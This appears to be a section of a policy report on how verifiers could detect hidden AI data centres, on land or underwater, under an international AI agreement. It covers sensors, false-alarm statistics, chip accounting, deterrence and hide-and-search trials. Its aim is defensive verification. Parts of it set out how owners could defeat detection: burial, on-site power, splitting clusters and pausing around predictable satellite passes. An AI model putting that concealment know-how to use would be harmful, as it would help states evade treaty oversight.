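Once the site is running, its vents are one of the better clues. A thermal camera barely detects warm air, but an ordinary telescope can detect it indirectly, because warm air bends light and makes the scenery behind it shimmer. Happer and colleagues consider exhaust air 30 K warmer than its surroundings, viewed from 3 km away through a lens 6 cm wide, against scenery 10 km away. They calculate that the scenery would seem to move by 110 times the smallest distance the lens can resolve. Their own inputs give 70 times, and they also overstate how strongly air bends light, so about 20 times is more realistic. For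 exhaust only 10 K warmer than its surroundings, the movement would be about 6 times that distance, which is still detectable. The method needs a distant background, so it hardly works from above, where the ground is only a few metres behind the warm air.

Several other methods detect machinery or the cavity itself. The table gives the distances at which JASON thought they might work.

| Method | What it could reveal | Distance | JASON's assessment |
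|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing images over time | Entrances and the site's outline | From aircraft or satellites | Promising |
| Ground vibration sensors (geophones) | Presence and position of machines | Up to 1 km | Promising |
| Sensors near power lines | Current and voltage | About 100 metres | Promising |
| Magnetic fields of machinery | Position of machines | About 1 km | Uncertain |
| Listening to natural or nearby vibrations | Size and shape of the cavity | About 100 metres | Uncertain |
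| Small changes in gravity | Size and shape of the cavity | About 100 metres | Uncertain |

The clearest vibration measurement in the report is of a 1 MW tunnel-boring machine, which geophones 50 metres above it recorded until it shut down. Happer and colleagues expect fans, lifts and other machinery at a finished site to be much harder to detect. The fans of a 10 MW site might together use hundreds of kilowatts, but they don't grind against the rock as a boring machine does. Searchers need at least three sensors to locate a machine. For the highest useful frequencies, the sensors must be within about 200 to 600 metres of the machine in solid rock, or 20 to 60 metres in soil. Koopmanschap and Barten add that vibration damping could defeat the method.

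Lasers can measure vibrations from further away by reflecting light off a surface. The report mentions aircraft and satellites as possible platforms, but it describes conventional lasers as impractical for measuring bare ground from more than a fraction of a kilometre, because air turbulence disturbs the beam. The vibrations of an exposed exhaust stack are much easier to measure.

Soil and rock hardly weaken mains-frequency magnetic fields, so burial gives little protection against magnetic sensors. JASON heard that airborne instruments could detect power lines up to 40 km away and up to 100 metres underground. Searchers could use such instruments to follow a cable to an unexplained load, but the field wouldn't show what the cable supplied.

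### Why these sensors confirm more than they search

The *MASINT Primer* (2022) from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, lists construction at underground facilities among the things geophysical sensors can detect. Scher and Thiergart cite the primer when they suggest using such sensors to make it harder to build underground data centres in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten cite it for their view that MASINT can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search. The primer doesn't say this, but the distances in the JASON report support their view.

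JASON thought that one geophone could cover a circle with a radius of at most 1 km. At that range, covering China would take about 3 million geophones, even if the circles could fit together without overlapping, and locating the sources of the signals would take three times as many. Searchers could instead place a few dozen around one suspicious mine, but they would need other evidence to choose the mine.

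Korea provides the best evidence of how hard it is to find underground facilities. Since 1974, South Korean and American forces have looked for North Korean tunnels under the demilitarised zone, a strip about 250 km long and 4 km wide. Hundreds of people searched with drilling rigs, seismic sensors and aerial photographs, and by 1990 they had found four tunnels. Defectors said that North Korea had completed about a dozen by the end of the 1970s, so the searchers may have found only a third. Happer and colleagues attribute the finds mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. The instruments mostly helped to pinpoint tunnels that the searchers already had reason to expect. Happer and colleagues also report that North Korea covered the sound of blasting with artillery practice, so searchers couldn't rely on unexplained explosions to reveal tunnelling.

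A data centre should be easier to detect than these tunnels, which needed little power or cooling once complete. But searchers in Korea could drill on their own side of the border and knew which way the tunnels would run. A foreign verifier would usually have neither advantage.

Instruments have improved since 1999, and the US government still pays for research on the problem. *Indirect Measurement of Underground Facility Expansion/Extent* (Champion, Dahlke and colleagues) describes methods for estimating an underground site's size and layout from seismic data, maps of the surface before and after digging, and traceroutes, which record the path of data through a network. According to NNSS, the Nevada nuclear security site that ran the project, a Department of Energy programme for detecting weapons proliferation has adopted its seismic methods. The project measures facilities that analysts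 already know about or suspect, so it too is closer to confirming sites than to searching for them.

Inspectors may also need to check under declared data centres, where a hidden room could share the building's power and cooling. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their declared designs. Measuring the electricity going in and the heat coming out would be a useful second check, because equipment in a room missing from the plans would still add to both.

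### Existing underwater data centres

Cooling is easy under water. Microsoft's Project Natick tested this in 2015 with a single rack 11 metres deep off California, and cooling took only 3% of the power. From 2018 to 2020 the company ran a larger capsule 36 metres deep off Orkney in Scotland. It held 864 servers but no graphics processors, and drew 240 kW. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft attributed this to the capsule's nitrogen atmosphere and the absence of people to bump into the equipment. The company formally ended the project in 2024.

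*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that only one company, Highlander of China, operates underwater data centres commercially. It has two capsules of about 400 servers each at a depth of about 35 metres off Hainan, and wants 100. Its newer site near Shanghai draws 2.3 MW and has a planned capacity of 24 MW, but isn't completely submerged. The American company Subsea Cloud advertises pods of about 1 MW, but Teague and colleagues couldn't find independent evidence that any were running.

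### What 100,000 chips would need on the seabed

Teague and colleagues assume that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 150 MW, or up to 200 MW if the owner chose denser hardware. At 2 MW per pod, the site would need 75 to 100 pods. Spaced 15 to 30 metres apart, the pods would cover between 1.7 hectares ($75\times 15^2$ square metres) and 9 hectares ($100\times 30^2$).

They describe these areas, and all their temperature and sound calculations, as order-of-magnitude estimates. The assumed 2 MW per pod is more than eight times the power of the Orkney capsule and higher than that of any underwater unit outsiders have verified. At 1 MW per pod, the site would need 150 to 200 pods and cover 3.4 to 18 hectares.

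Power wouldn't be a serious obstacle, since existing submarine cables carry gigawatts. Connecting the chips would be harder, because the optical cables that usually link racks to the first layer of switches reach about 50 metres, and even the densest layout would be about 130 metres across. The owner could solve this by spending more on different equipment, so Teague and colleagues consider repairs the main obstacle.

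Their evidence comes from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Meta counted these interruptions, whereas the figures for area, temperature and sound are estimates. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians often have to unplug and reconnect network parts or clean dust from optical fibres, which they can't do inside a sealed pod.

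But an interruption doesn't always require a repair. Software can often restart the run without the faulty machine, so the number of machines the site would lose for good matters more. If every interruption at Meta had permanently disabled a server with eight chips, the cluster would have lost 20% of its chips in 54 days and 38% in 100. If only one in ten had done so, it would have lost about 4% in 100 days, which an owner could cover with spare servers. Teague and colleagues don't estimate this share. They conclude that a state could compensate with spare equipment and duplicate connections, but with severe delays. The low failure rate off Orkney should reassure the owner only slightly, because a nitrogen atmosphere prevents corrosion in servers but not faults in optical connections.

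### Would the sea surface warm?

Teague and colleagues estimate the warming by assuming that the site's heat mixes evenly into the water flowing past. The temperature rise is then

$$\Delta T=\frac{P}{C\,v\,w\,h}$$

where $P$ is the heat, $C$ the heat capacity of a cubic metre of water, $v$ the speed of the current, $w$ the width of the site across the current, and $h$ the depth of the layer that warms. For a rise of 0.3 °C, which they treat as the most that natural variation would hide, the current would have to be

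$$v=\frac{2\times10^8}{4.0\times10^6\times0.3\times100\times10}\approx0.17\ \text{m/s}$$

This assumes 200 MW, a site 100 metres wide and a warm layer 10 metres deep. Coastal currents are usually much faster than that, so the paper predicts that thermal detection will fail in most open coastal water.

For calm water such as a lake, they assume a current of only 5 millimetres per second, but also change the site to 150 MW and a width of 300 metres. If the heat mixes through all 35 metres of water, then

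$$\Delta T=\frac{1.5\times10^8}{4.18\times10^6\times0.005\times300\times35}\approx0.7\ \text{°C}$$

If it stays in a 10-metre layer, as it might in summer, the rise is 2.4 °C.

The two results aren't directly comparable because their assumptions differ. With the lake example's power and width, a current of just 0.04 metres per second would keep the rise in a 10-metre layer below 0.3 °C. With the coastal example's power and width, the same layer in the lake would warm by nearly 10 °C. Each example's assumptions work against the paper's conclusion, so the contrast between calm water and open coast is probably stronger than in its figures.

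In both settings, surface warming is a less reliable sign in summer, when warm water floats on top of colder, denser water. Heat from pods 35 metres down might warm only the deep water, which would stop rising when it met the warmer layer above. The surface could then stay almost unchanged, even in a lake.

The 0.3 °C figure comes from the natural variation in temperature in calmer ocean basins, so it isn't a firm limit on what satellites can detect. Averaging 36 independent images of the same place would reduce a random variation of 0.3 °C to 0.05 °C, although tides would complicate this by moving the warm patch. Teague and colleagues also point out that HotSat-2 lacks the long-wave channels needed to measure absolute sea temperature. But a searcher mainly needs to know whether one patch is warmer than the water beside it, which a mid-wave image taken at night could show.

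Satellites have tracked warm water much further from a known source, up to 100 km from the Younggwang nuclear plant in South Korea. But the plant generates about 5,900 MW of electricity and discards roughly twice that as heat, about 60 times the output of the larger underwater site. It also releases the heat at the surface, from one point.

The heat from a 10 MW site would be even harder to find. If five pods were spread over a width of 100 metres, a current of less than 1 centimetre per second would be enough to keep the temperature rise in a 10-metre-thick layer of water below 0.3 °C.

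### Listening for transformers

Sound travels much better through water than light or radio waves do. The transformers in the pods would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the mains frequency. Teague and colleagues start from the noise of similar transformers on land, convert it to pressure in water, subtract the sound that the pod's shell would block, and add the contributions of 75 to 100 pods. They estimate 127 to 147 decibels at 1 metre, with an uncertainty of 15 decibels either way. These figures use the scale for underwater sound, which isn't comparable with decibels in air.

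They assume that the signal loses 15 decibels for each tenfold increase in distance and that a sensor can detect it at 75 decibels. This gives a range of 3 to 60 km, but they consider 5 to 20 km more realistic because shallow water weakens sound more than the formula implies. That justifies lowering the upper limit, but not raising the lower one from 3 to 5 km. They also use background noise from a deep-water site, although coasts are generally noisier. In their formula, an error of 15 decibels changes the range tenfold, so the true range could be less than 1 km. Five pods would be about 12 decibels quieter than the full site, which would cut a range of 5 to 20 km to roughly 1 to 3 km.

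The US Navy's network for tracking submarines wouldn't solve this problem because it relies on a natural sound channel typically 600 to 1,200 metres deep, and the pods would be in shallow water near the coast. A state's territorial sea extends 22 km from its shore, so a foreign verifier would probably have to place sensors inside it. An aircraft or ship could drop floating sensors, which last up to eight hours and show the direction of a sound. Two would be enough to locate the source, but the host state might notice them.

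The verifier would then have to work out what was making the sound. Ships' generators, offshore platforms, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. The paper gives 156 decibels for a single offshore wind turbine, so one turbine could be louder than the whole data centre. A stationary source where nobody has declared an installation would be more suspicious, but it might still be a forgotten pump.

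An underwater drone with sonar could settle the question by imaging the pods. Scanning a strip 200 metres wide at 2 metres per second, it would cover 10 square kilometres around a suspicious sound in about seven hours. But the host could easily detect the drone, so Teague and colleagues think the agreement would have to expressly permit such surveys. They argue that a state would attract suspicion if it refused the surveys or permanent underwater microphones. This is partly true, but the microphones could also track the state's submarines, so it would have a good reason to refuse them even if it had no hidden data centre.

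### Building and repairing an underwater site

Satellite cameras and radar cannot detect pods 35 metres underwater, but they can observe the ships and shipyards needed to install them. Teague and colleagues therefore expect a site to be easier to detect during construction and repair than during normal operation.

About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that such a site needs. They normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find ships that have stopped doing so. Analysts already combine these two sources to look for illegal fishing and sanctions violations. A cable-laying ship that stopped broadcasting off a coast with no announced project would justify a closer look. But many of these ships lay cables for wind farms and islands, so a power cable with a plausible purpose might attract no attention. A cable that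 was in place before the agreement began would not attract attention either.

The evidence about shipyards is weaker. Teague and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 yards could build the pods, partly because only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. They acknowledge that mass production could spread the work over more yards. A pod at 35 metres must also withstand only about three and a half atmospheres of extra pressure, far less than a submarine, and Subsea Cloud's design avoids this pressure difference by filling the pod with a liquid at the same pressure as the sea. Many more companies could therefore probably build a pod, and verifiers who watched only submarine yards might miss it.

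Repairs would give searchers more chances to find the site. If technicians had to raise pods regularly during a training run, crane ships would keep returning to the same place, and satellites could notice them even if they had missed the construction. The number of visits would depend on the share of faults that need a repair. An owner with enough spare servers could leave the pods alone for months, and the site would then be much harder to find.

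### Land or seabed

Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would more likely put a site underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building than at sea, because technicians could reach the machines to repair them and equipment could arrive in normal deliveries. They concede that a site on land may be easier to detect once it is running, but they expect the difficulty of hiding construction at sea to outweigh this. Their argument about repairs is convincing, but their overall comparison is less secure because they make no calculations for sites on land.

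Whether an underground site's need to shed heat would give it away seems to depend on its size. At 150 MW, a site cooled by air that warms by 10 K would have to expel about 12,500 cubic metres of air per second through some 1,250 square metres of openings, far more than even a very large mine needs. A buried site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore almost certainly need cooling towers above ground or a river, lake or coast nearby, and searchers could concentrate on places that have them. A 10 MW site would need about as much airflow as a large working mine, so its vents alone wouldn't look suspicious.

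A smaller underwater site would also be more practical than the one Teague and colleagues examined. At a fifteenth of the size, it would need only five pods and have about one interruption every seven or eight hours instead of every half hour. But an owner who can hide a 10 MW site among ordinary buildings or in a mine gains little by moving it to the seabed, where every repair needs a ship. Underwater sites would become a greater concern if searchers got much better at finding sites of that size on land.

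## Making detection hold up against concealment

Owners who know how a search works can choose a location, size and power supply that make their site harder to detect. The search therefore has to work against owners who have prepared for it, while producing few enough false alarms for inspectors to follow up.

### Why most flagged buildings are innocent

Suppose that a country has 100,000 buildings that could contain a site large enough to matter, and that five of them do. Night-time thermal images flag 90% of the hidden sites and 1% of the innocent buildings. (These rates are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones.) Searchers would expect to flag 4.5 hidden sites and about 1,000 innocent buildings, so the chance that a flagged building is guilty is

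$$\frac{0.9\times5}{0.9\times5+0.01\times99{,}995}\approx0.45\%$$

Inspectors who visited 100 of the flagged buildings at random would probably find nothing.

Now suppose that analysts look at the flagged buildings in ordinary photographs and check for an unusual amount of cooling equipment. This method flags 70% of hidden sites and 1% of innocent buildings. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the thermal images, about ten innocent buildings remain on the list along with about three hidden sites, and the chance of guilt rises to 24%. Each method multiplies the odds of guilt by its detection rate divided by its false positive rate:

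$$\frac{5}{99{,}995}\times\frac{0.9}{0.01}\times\frac{0.7}{0.01}\approx0.32$$

The odds are about one to three. Under this formula, searchers gain more by reducing false alarms than by catching a few more sites. Raising the thermal detection rate from 90% to 99% would improve the odds by only 10%, whereas lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would improve them tenfold.

Requiring both signs lowers the expected number of hidden sites on the list from 4.5 to 3.15. Accepting either sign would raise it to 4.85, but would also flag nearly 2,000 innocent buildings.

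### When one measure defeats both methods

The 24% figure holds only if the two methods' errors are independent, and the errors from thermal images and photographs are not. Both methods rely on cooling equipment that is visible from above, so burying a site can hide it from both, and a refrigerated warehouse can produce a false positive in both.

The table shows what happens if three of the five sites are underground and neither method detects them, and if the photographs repeat a tenth of the thermal images' false alarms instead of a hundredth.

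| Case | Hidden sites flagged, out of 5 | Innocent buildings flagged | Chance that a flagged building is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal images alone | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.45% |
| Both methods, independent mistakes | 3.15 | 10 | 24% |
| Both methods, three sites buried | 1.26 | 10 | 11% |
| Both methods, shared false alarms | 3.15 | 100 | 3% |
| Both methods, burial and shared false alarms | 1.26 | 100 | 1.2% |

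Burying three sites also raises the chance that searchers miss all five, from less than 1% to 14%. If all five were underground, the search would find none of them but would still send inspectors to about ten innocent buildings. Ten clean inspections might then look like good evidence that the country was complying.

Searchers should therefore combine methods that rely on different kinds of evidence. Electricity records complement thermal images better than photographs do, because burying a site doesn't reduce the power it uses. But the owner can take other concealment measures, each of which weakens a different group of methods.

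| Concealment | Methods it weakens together | What searchers can still look for |
|---|---|---|
| Burying the site | Photographs and thermal images | Excavation, vents, electricity use |
| Generating power on site | Electricity records and grid measurements | Generators, fuel deliveries, heat |
| Splitting the chips among small sites | Photographs, thermal images and electricity records | Extra staff, purchases and network links |
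| Putting the chips in a declared data centre | Photographs, thermal images and electricity records | Gaps in chip records, evidence from staff or inspections |

The last two measures defeat nearly all remote sensing at once, so adding another satellite would do little against them.

### Making an owner hide the same site several times

An agreement can be designed so that an owner has to defeat several detection methods at different times, for example by having searchers watch construction as well as operation. A working site can look like a warehouse, but searchers may have photographs of the foundations, cooling equipment and power cable trench from before the roof went on. If a tip arrives years later, analysts can go back through stored images, which the owner can't change.

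Deliveries of the chips themselves are a weak clue because so few are needed. A cluster of 10,000 H100s comes in 1,250 eight-chip servers, which would fit in about 16 lorries at four servers to a rack and 20 racks to a lorry. Monitoring the sellers of large transformers, chillers and generators is more practical, because they have fewer customers and keep records of where the equipment went.

A baseline records what buildings looked like and how much power they used before the agreement, which reduces the number of candidates. Suppose that 3% of the 100,000 buildings gained new cooling equipment or a larger power connection after the baseline, and that the five hidden sites were among them. Thermal imaging would then wrongly flag 30 buildings instead of 1,000, and a flagged building would have a 13% chance of being a hidden site, even without a second method. A baseline doesn't help find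 a site that already existed, and may hinder the search, because it makes the site look normal. Negotiations give owners warning, so the baseline should come from images and records from before the negotiations began.

Unpredictable timing makes it costly to pause the work whenever a sensor is due. If a site runs for a share $f$ of the time and searchers look at $n$ random moments, the chance that they catch it running at least once is

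$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If an owner ran the site only half of the time, five random looks would have a 97% chance of finding it running at least once, and a 100-day training run would take 200 days. An owner who knew the five times in advance could avoid detection by pausing for a few hours each time. Commercial satellites follow predictable orbits, so the random looks have to come from aircraft, inspectors or fixed sensors.

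Fixed sensors should reveal tampering. A sensor can sign each reading with a secret digital key and send one every hour, so that a missing or forged reading gives inspectors a reason to visit. But sensors also break without tampering. If each of 1,000 sites had one sensor that broke once every five years, inspectors would have to investigate 200 failures a year. With two sensors at every site and repairs within three days, fewer than one site a year would lose both at once, on average. A double failure would therefore be suspicious, unless a storm or power cut had caused it.

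### Which signs should trigger an inspection

Remote sensing can only identify suspected sites, so the agreement also needs a way to confirm or rule out each one. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections. One of the six is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI.

The parties could agree in advance on what would trigger an inspection, such as an unexplained continuous load above 2 MW, cooling equipment far too large for the declared use, or a pair of sensors that have stopped reporting. Agreed triggers make it harder to dismiss a request as espionage. But an owner who knows the limits can stay under them, so the parties should choose some inspections at random. Random inspections of buildings that no method has flagged are also the only way to learn what the methods miss.

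Small sites need their own trigger. MIRI describes an evader who collects thousands of chips in groups below the reporting threshold and, if inspectors find one group, denies doing anything prohibited. The draft treaty therefore also limits the speed of connections between unmonitored clusters to 25 gigabits per second, which is slower than the links inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Inspectors who found a faster link at a small site would not have to prove what the chips were computing.

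A state may refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest making refusal a violation of the procedure and presuming that it indicates a real breach, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption is fair only if the triggers for inspection rarely produce false alarms. A state that received 1,000 requests a year because of false alarms would have good reason to refuse most of them.

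### How many inspections are enough

Disagreement over the number of inspections helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on distant seismometers, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained seismic events on Soviet territory. By early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven visits a year. The Soviet Union offered two or three and considered any more a cover for spying. The two sides never agreed on the number, or on what inspectors could do during a visit. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

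For AI sites, how much such a gap matters depends on how good the sensors are. The list from the two independent methods has about 13 buildings, three of which are hidden AI sites. Three random visits would have a 58% chance of finding at least one of them, and seven would have a 93% chance. With the list from thermal images alone, the chances would be only about 1% and 3%. In that case, the choice between three and seven visits would make little difference, and negotiators would do better to spend their time on access to electricity records or chip inventories.

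Inspectors could also cover more buildings over time, but at three visits a year they would need more than four years to check all 13. That may be too slow to prevent a violation, since a large enough site could finish a training run in 100 days.

### Counting the chips that could be missing

Even a perfectly concealed site needs chips, so a state can't hide more computing than chip records leave unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten use this reasoning to reach their limit of about a million hidden chips. Epoch's data link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million are elsewhere, and some of them belong to small known companies.

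The reduction from 4.5 million to one million is based on judgement rather than a count. If investigators traced only half of the 4.5 million, 2.25 million would be missing.

A more serious problem is that the estimate treats chips with a known owner as accounted for. A state that wanted a hidden cluster could order a large domestic company to hand over some of its chips but still list them as its own. If 2% of the 15.7 million chips were not where their owners said, there would be another 314,000 hidden chips, enough for 31 sites of 10,000. The estimate of one million is therefore an upper limit only if the recorded owners are honest and haven't lost any chips.

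Smuggling can make sales records very inaccurate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of US export controls through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is estimated undiscovered smuggling. The median is about two-thirds of Koopmanschap and Barten's million chips, and the upper end exceeds it. The comparison is rough because one chip can count as more or less than one H100-equivalent.

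The same study describes the 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those two sources. The ownership data attribute a similar number, 1.12 million, to China without a named owner. If the match isn't a coincidence, many smuggled chips may be listed under owners elsewhere, perhaps the companies that first bought them. Some might be among the 15.7 million that look traced.

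But China wouldn't necessarily hide smuggled chips from an agreement. Buyers conceal them from American export officials, and often use them in ordinary commercial data centres. An amnesty for smuggled chips at the start of an agreement could bring many of them into the declarations.

The count also leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which Koopmanschap and Barten exclude from their study. It becomes outdated as factories produce more chips, unless someone tracks the new ones. Once tracking starts, the verifier's position improves over time, because hidden chips wear out and their owner can't replace them. If a tenth failed each year, about half would be left after six and a half years.

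Counting alone could rule out a hidden cluster only if the records were nearly complete. A cluster of 10,000 chips is 0.05% of 20.2 million, so the parties would have to account for 99.95% of all chips to rule one out. For a cluster of 100,000, the figure is 99.5%.

Random checks could cheaply test whether declared chips are where their owners say they are. If inspectors picked 6,000 chips at random from the declared inventory and found every one in its recorded place, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.05% were missing. Each chip would need a serial number that its owner couldn't copy, and owners would have to hand over broken chips instead of simply reporting them as scrapped. The checks wouldn't find chips that were never in the inventory, but they would make it much riskier for a known owner to divert chips secretly.

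### The AI 2040 estimate of a covert project

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has published a more detailed estimate of what a state could hide. Its *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States, China and other countries delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan, called Plan A, relies on jointly controlling new chips, searching for existing ones, and moving nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. One supplement covers covert projects.

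The supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan equally well. It then estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The discussion of a follow-up post, AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, quotes this range as an 80% confidence interval and gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project later. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

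Other accounts of the plan give similar shares. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group expects investigators to find 98.5% of existing chips, partly because most are in huge data centres and partly because manufacturers have customer records. Rodriguez and Cox write that the plan assumes about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that states could declare.

These shares are much lower than Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of a million chips, which is about 5% of the total they count. Their figure is a rough limit based on today's public records, while the AI Futures Project estimates what would remain after a determined search. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling is about 3% of Koopmanschap and Barten's total, over twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. However, the smugglers were evading only one country's export controls, whereas in the scenario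 both governments cooperate in tracing chips. The AI Futures Project's estimate is plausible if that cooperation works, but otherwise looks optimistic given the smuggling record.

#### How much time searchers would have

The group thinks a small hidden share of computing would be tolerable because a project with less computing progresses more slowly. Its best guess is that a tenfold reduction in computing makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds for larger reductions, a project with 1.5% of the world's computing would be about 26 times slower than one with all of it, with a range of 10 to 44 times across the interval. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group concludes that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

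No single company has all the world's computing. If the leading project had a tenth of it, the hidden project would have more than a seventh as much computing as the leading project and be only about four times slower. The claim of more than a decade therefore depends on how quickly the leading project would have succeeded and what share of the world's chips it would have used.

A long delay would give searchers more chances. The authors think someone would very likely detect a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but they are more confident that no such project will exist by 2040. Their confidence about 2040 comes from technologies that don't yet work well enough, such as lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data. The follow-up post lists both as research worth accelerating.

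If searchers had the same independent chance of finding a hidden project every year, a yearly chance of 5% would give 40% over ten years, 10% would give 65%, and 20% would give 89%. In practice, the project would probably be easiest to find while its owner was diverting chips and building the site. If searchers missed it then, its concealment probably works against their current methods, and the yearly chance would fall unless they changed those methods.

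#### Criticisms of the model

The follow-up post says that many of the authors had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, that they remain substantially uncertain, and that further work could significantly improve the analysis. They ask which early measures would make covert projects much less viable.

Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement have concentrated on algorithms. One argues that public research could lead to an algorithm efficient enough for superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case controlling large data centres wouldn't be enough. Another points out that if both governments learned of such an algorithm, either could run it secretly. The AI Futures Project replies that its plan makes significant attempts to slow progress in algorithms. The plan lets computing power grow instead, because algorithms can spread to a covert project but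 extra computing power can't.

This reply is reasonable as long as the restrictions on research hold, but it shows how much the estimate depends on progress in algorithms, which heat and power sensors cannot detect.

Tom Davidson, whom the follow-up post cites, objects that the growth in computing under the plan adds "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that states could quickly redirect to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. The post acknowledges that an agreement limiting chips instead of algorithms would address this and be easier to enforce. Limiting chips would also help a physical search, because a project that hid 1% of the total stock would have fewer chips.

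### Deterrence needs detection

Searchers don't need to be certain of finding a site if the owner would lose enough by being caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies an idea that Aumann and Lindell developed in cryptography, the covert adversary, who will cheat only if the cheating is likely to stay secret. If success is worth $G$, discovery costs $L$ and the chance of discovery is $p$, cheating doesn't pay when

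$$p>\frac{G}{G+L}$$

If a developer would lose four times as much from discovery as it would gain from success, a chance of discovery above 20% is enough to deter it. A government that expects a hidden project to bring a decisive military advantage may see the gain from success as four times the loss from discovery, and the chance would then have to exceed 80%. The same search could therefore deter a company that wants to save money but not a state that expects to win an arms race.

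Some proposals would raise $L$ by threatening to destroy the project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states could deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. *AI 2040* includes a related regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". Jason Ross Arnold objects that deterrence by sabotage presumes that rivals can observe each other's projects, which they may fail to do. A government can't sabotage a cluster it doesn't know about, and a rival that expects its cluster to stay hidden has little reason to fear the threat.

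False alarms strengthen Arnold's objection, because even with two independent methods, three in four flagged buildings were innocent. Inspecting an innocent building wastes a day, whereas attacking one is an act of war without cause. Sabotage therefore requires much better evidence than inspection, and an agreement without inspections would have no safe way to obtain it. Deterrence through sabotage would work best for very large sites, which searchers can already identify with some confidence.

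### Trials in which one team hides and another searches

The best way to test whether a search withstands concealment is to have a team of experts try to defeat it. The blind trial of thermal satellites proposed earlier uses data centres whose owners aren't hiding them, so it would measure only how well the satellites detect unconcealed sites. In a hide-and-search trial, one team would get a budget, a region and a site of known size to hide, and a separate team would try to find it.

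Most of the test doesn't need AI chips. Banks of electric heaters, which engineers already use to test generators, produce as much heat per megawatt as servers do. Running 1 MW of heaters for 30 days uses 720 megawatt-hours, which costs about $72,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The hiding team would still need to install realistic cooling equipment, and a smaller part of the trial would need real servers to test radio receivers and measurements of the training rhythm.

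In a trial where one team hides sites and another searches for them, some regions should contain no hidden site, and the searchers shouldn't know which. Otherwise they would always name their best suspect, and the organisers couldn't measure false alarms. The hiding team should know every method in use, because a state would study them too. Both teams should then learn how the round went and repeat the trial. A method whose detection rate drops from 80% to 10% in the second round relied on surprise, and an agreement shouldn't depend on it.

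The organisers should record which methods detected each site, to measure how often the methods miss the same sites. Suppose satellites find 12 of 20 hidden sites and electricity records find 10. If the two methods are independent, about four sites should escape both. If eight escape both, the satellites found every site that the records did, so the records added no new sites.

The results should include how much money the hiding team spent, how many weeks it lost and how much computing it gave up to stay hidden. A search that finds only half of the sites may still be useful if concealment doubles the cost and takes an extra year. The organisers could publish these totals and the detection rates while keeping the successful hiding methods confidential.

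Nobody seems to have published such a trial for data centres. Baker and colleagues say more work is needed before states can rely on AI verification, including pilot programmes and red teaming, in which experts attack a system to expose its weaknesses. The AI Futures Project says it is considering significant prizes for research on the open questions in its plan, including covert projects.

Arms-control exercises come closer, though none tested a search of a whole country. In FT-34, a 1967 American field test, inspectors with different levels of access watched nuclear weapons, some fake, being dismantled. Greater access helped them recognise the fakes but also revealed more classified information. Inspectors would face the same trade-off inside an AI data centre. In the 2014 test-ban exercise in Jordan, the inspectors started with a defined search area and worked through a single scenario,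 so the exercise couldn't produce a detection rate.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites, but neither they nor foreign intelligence agencies recognised the country's large secret programme to enrich uranium. After the war, inspectors with far wider access uncovered it, with help from a defector. The case suggests that a search can miss even large industrial sites when nobody knows what to look for, and that access and informants can reveal what images have missed. It is weaker evidence about current sensors, which are much better than those of 1991, and about states that haven't just lost a war and can still keep inspectors out.
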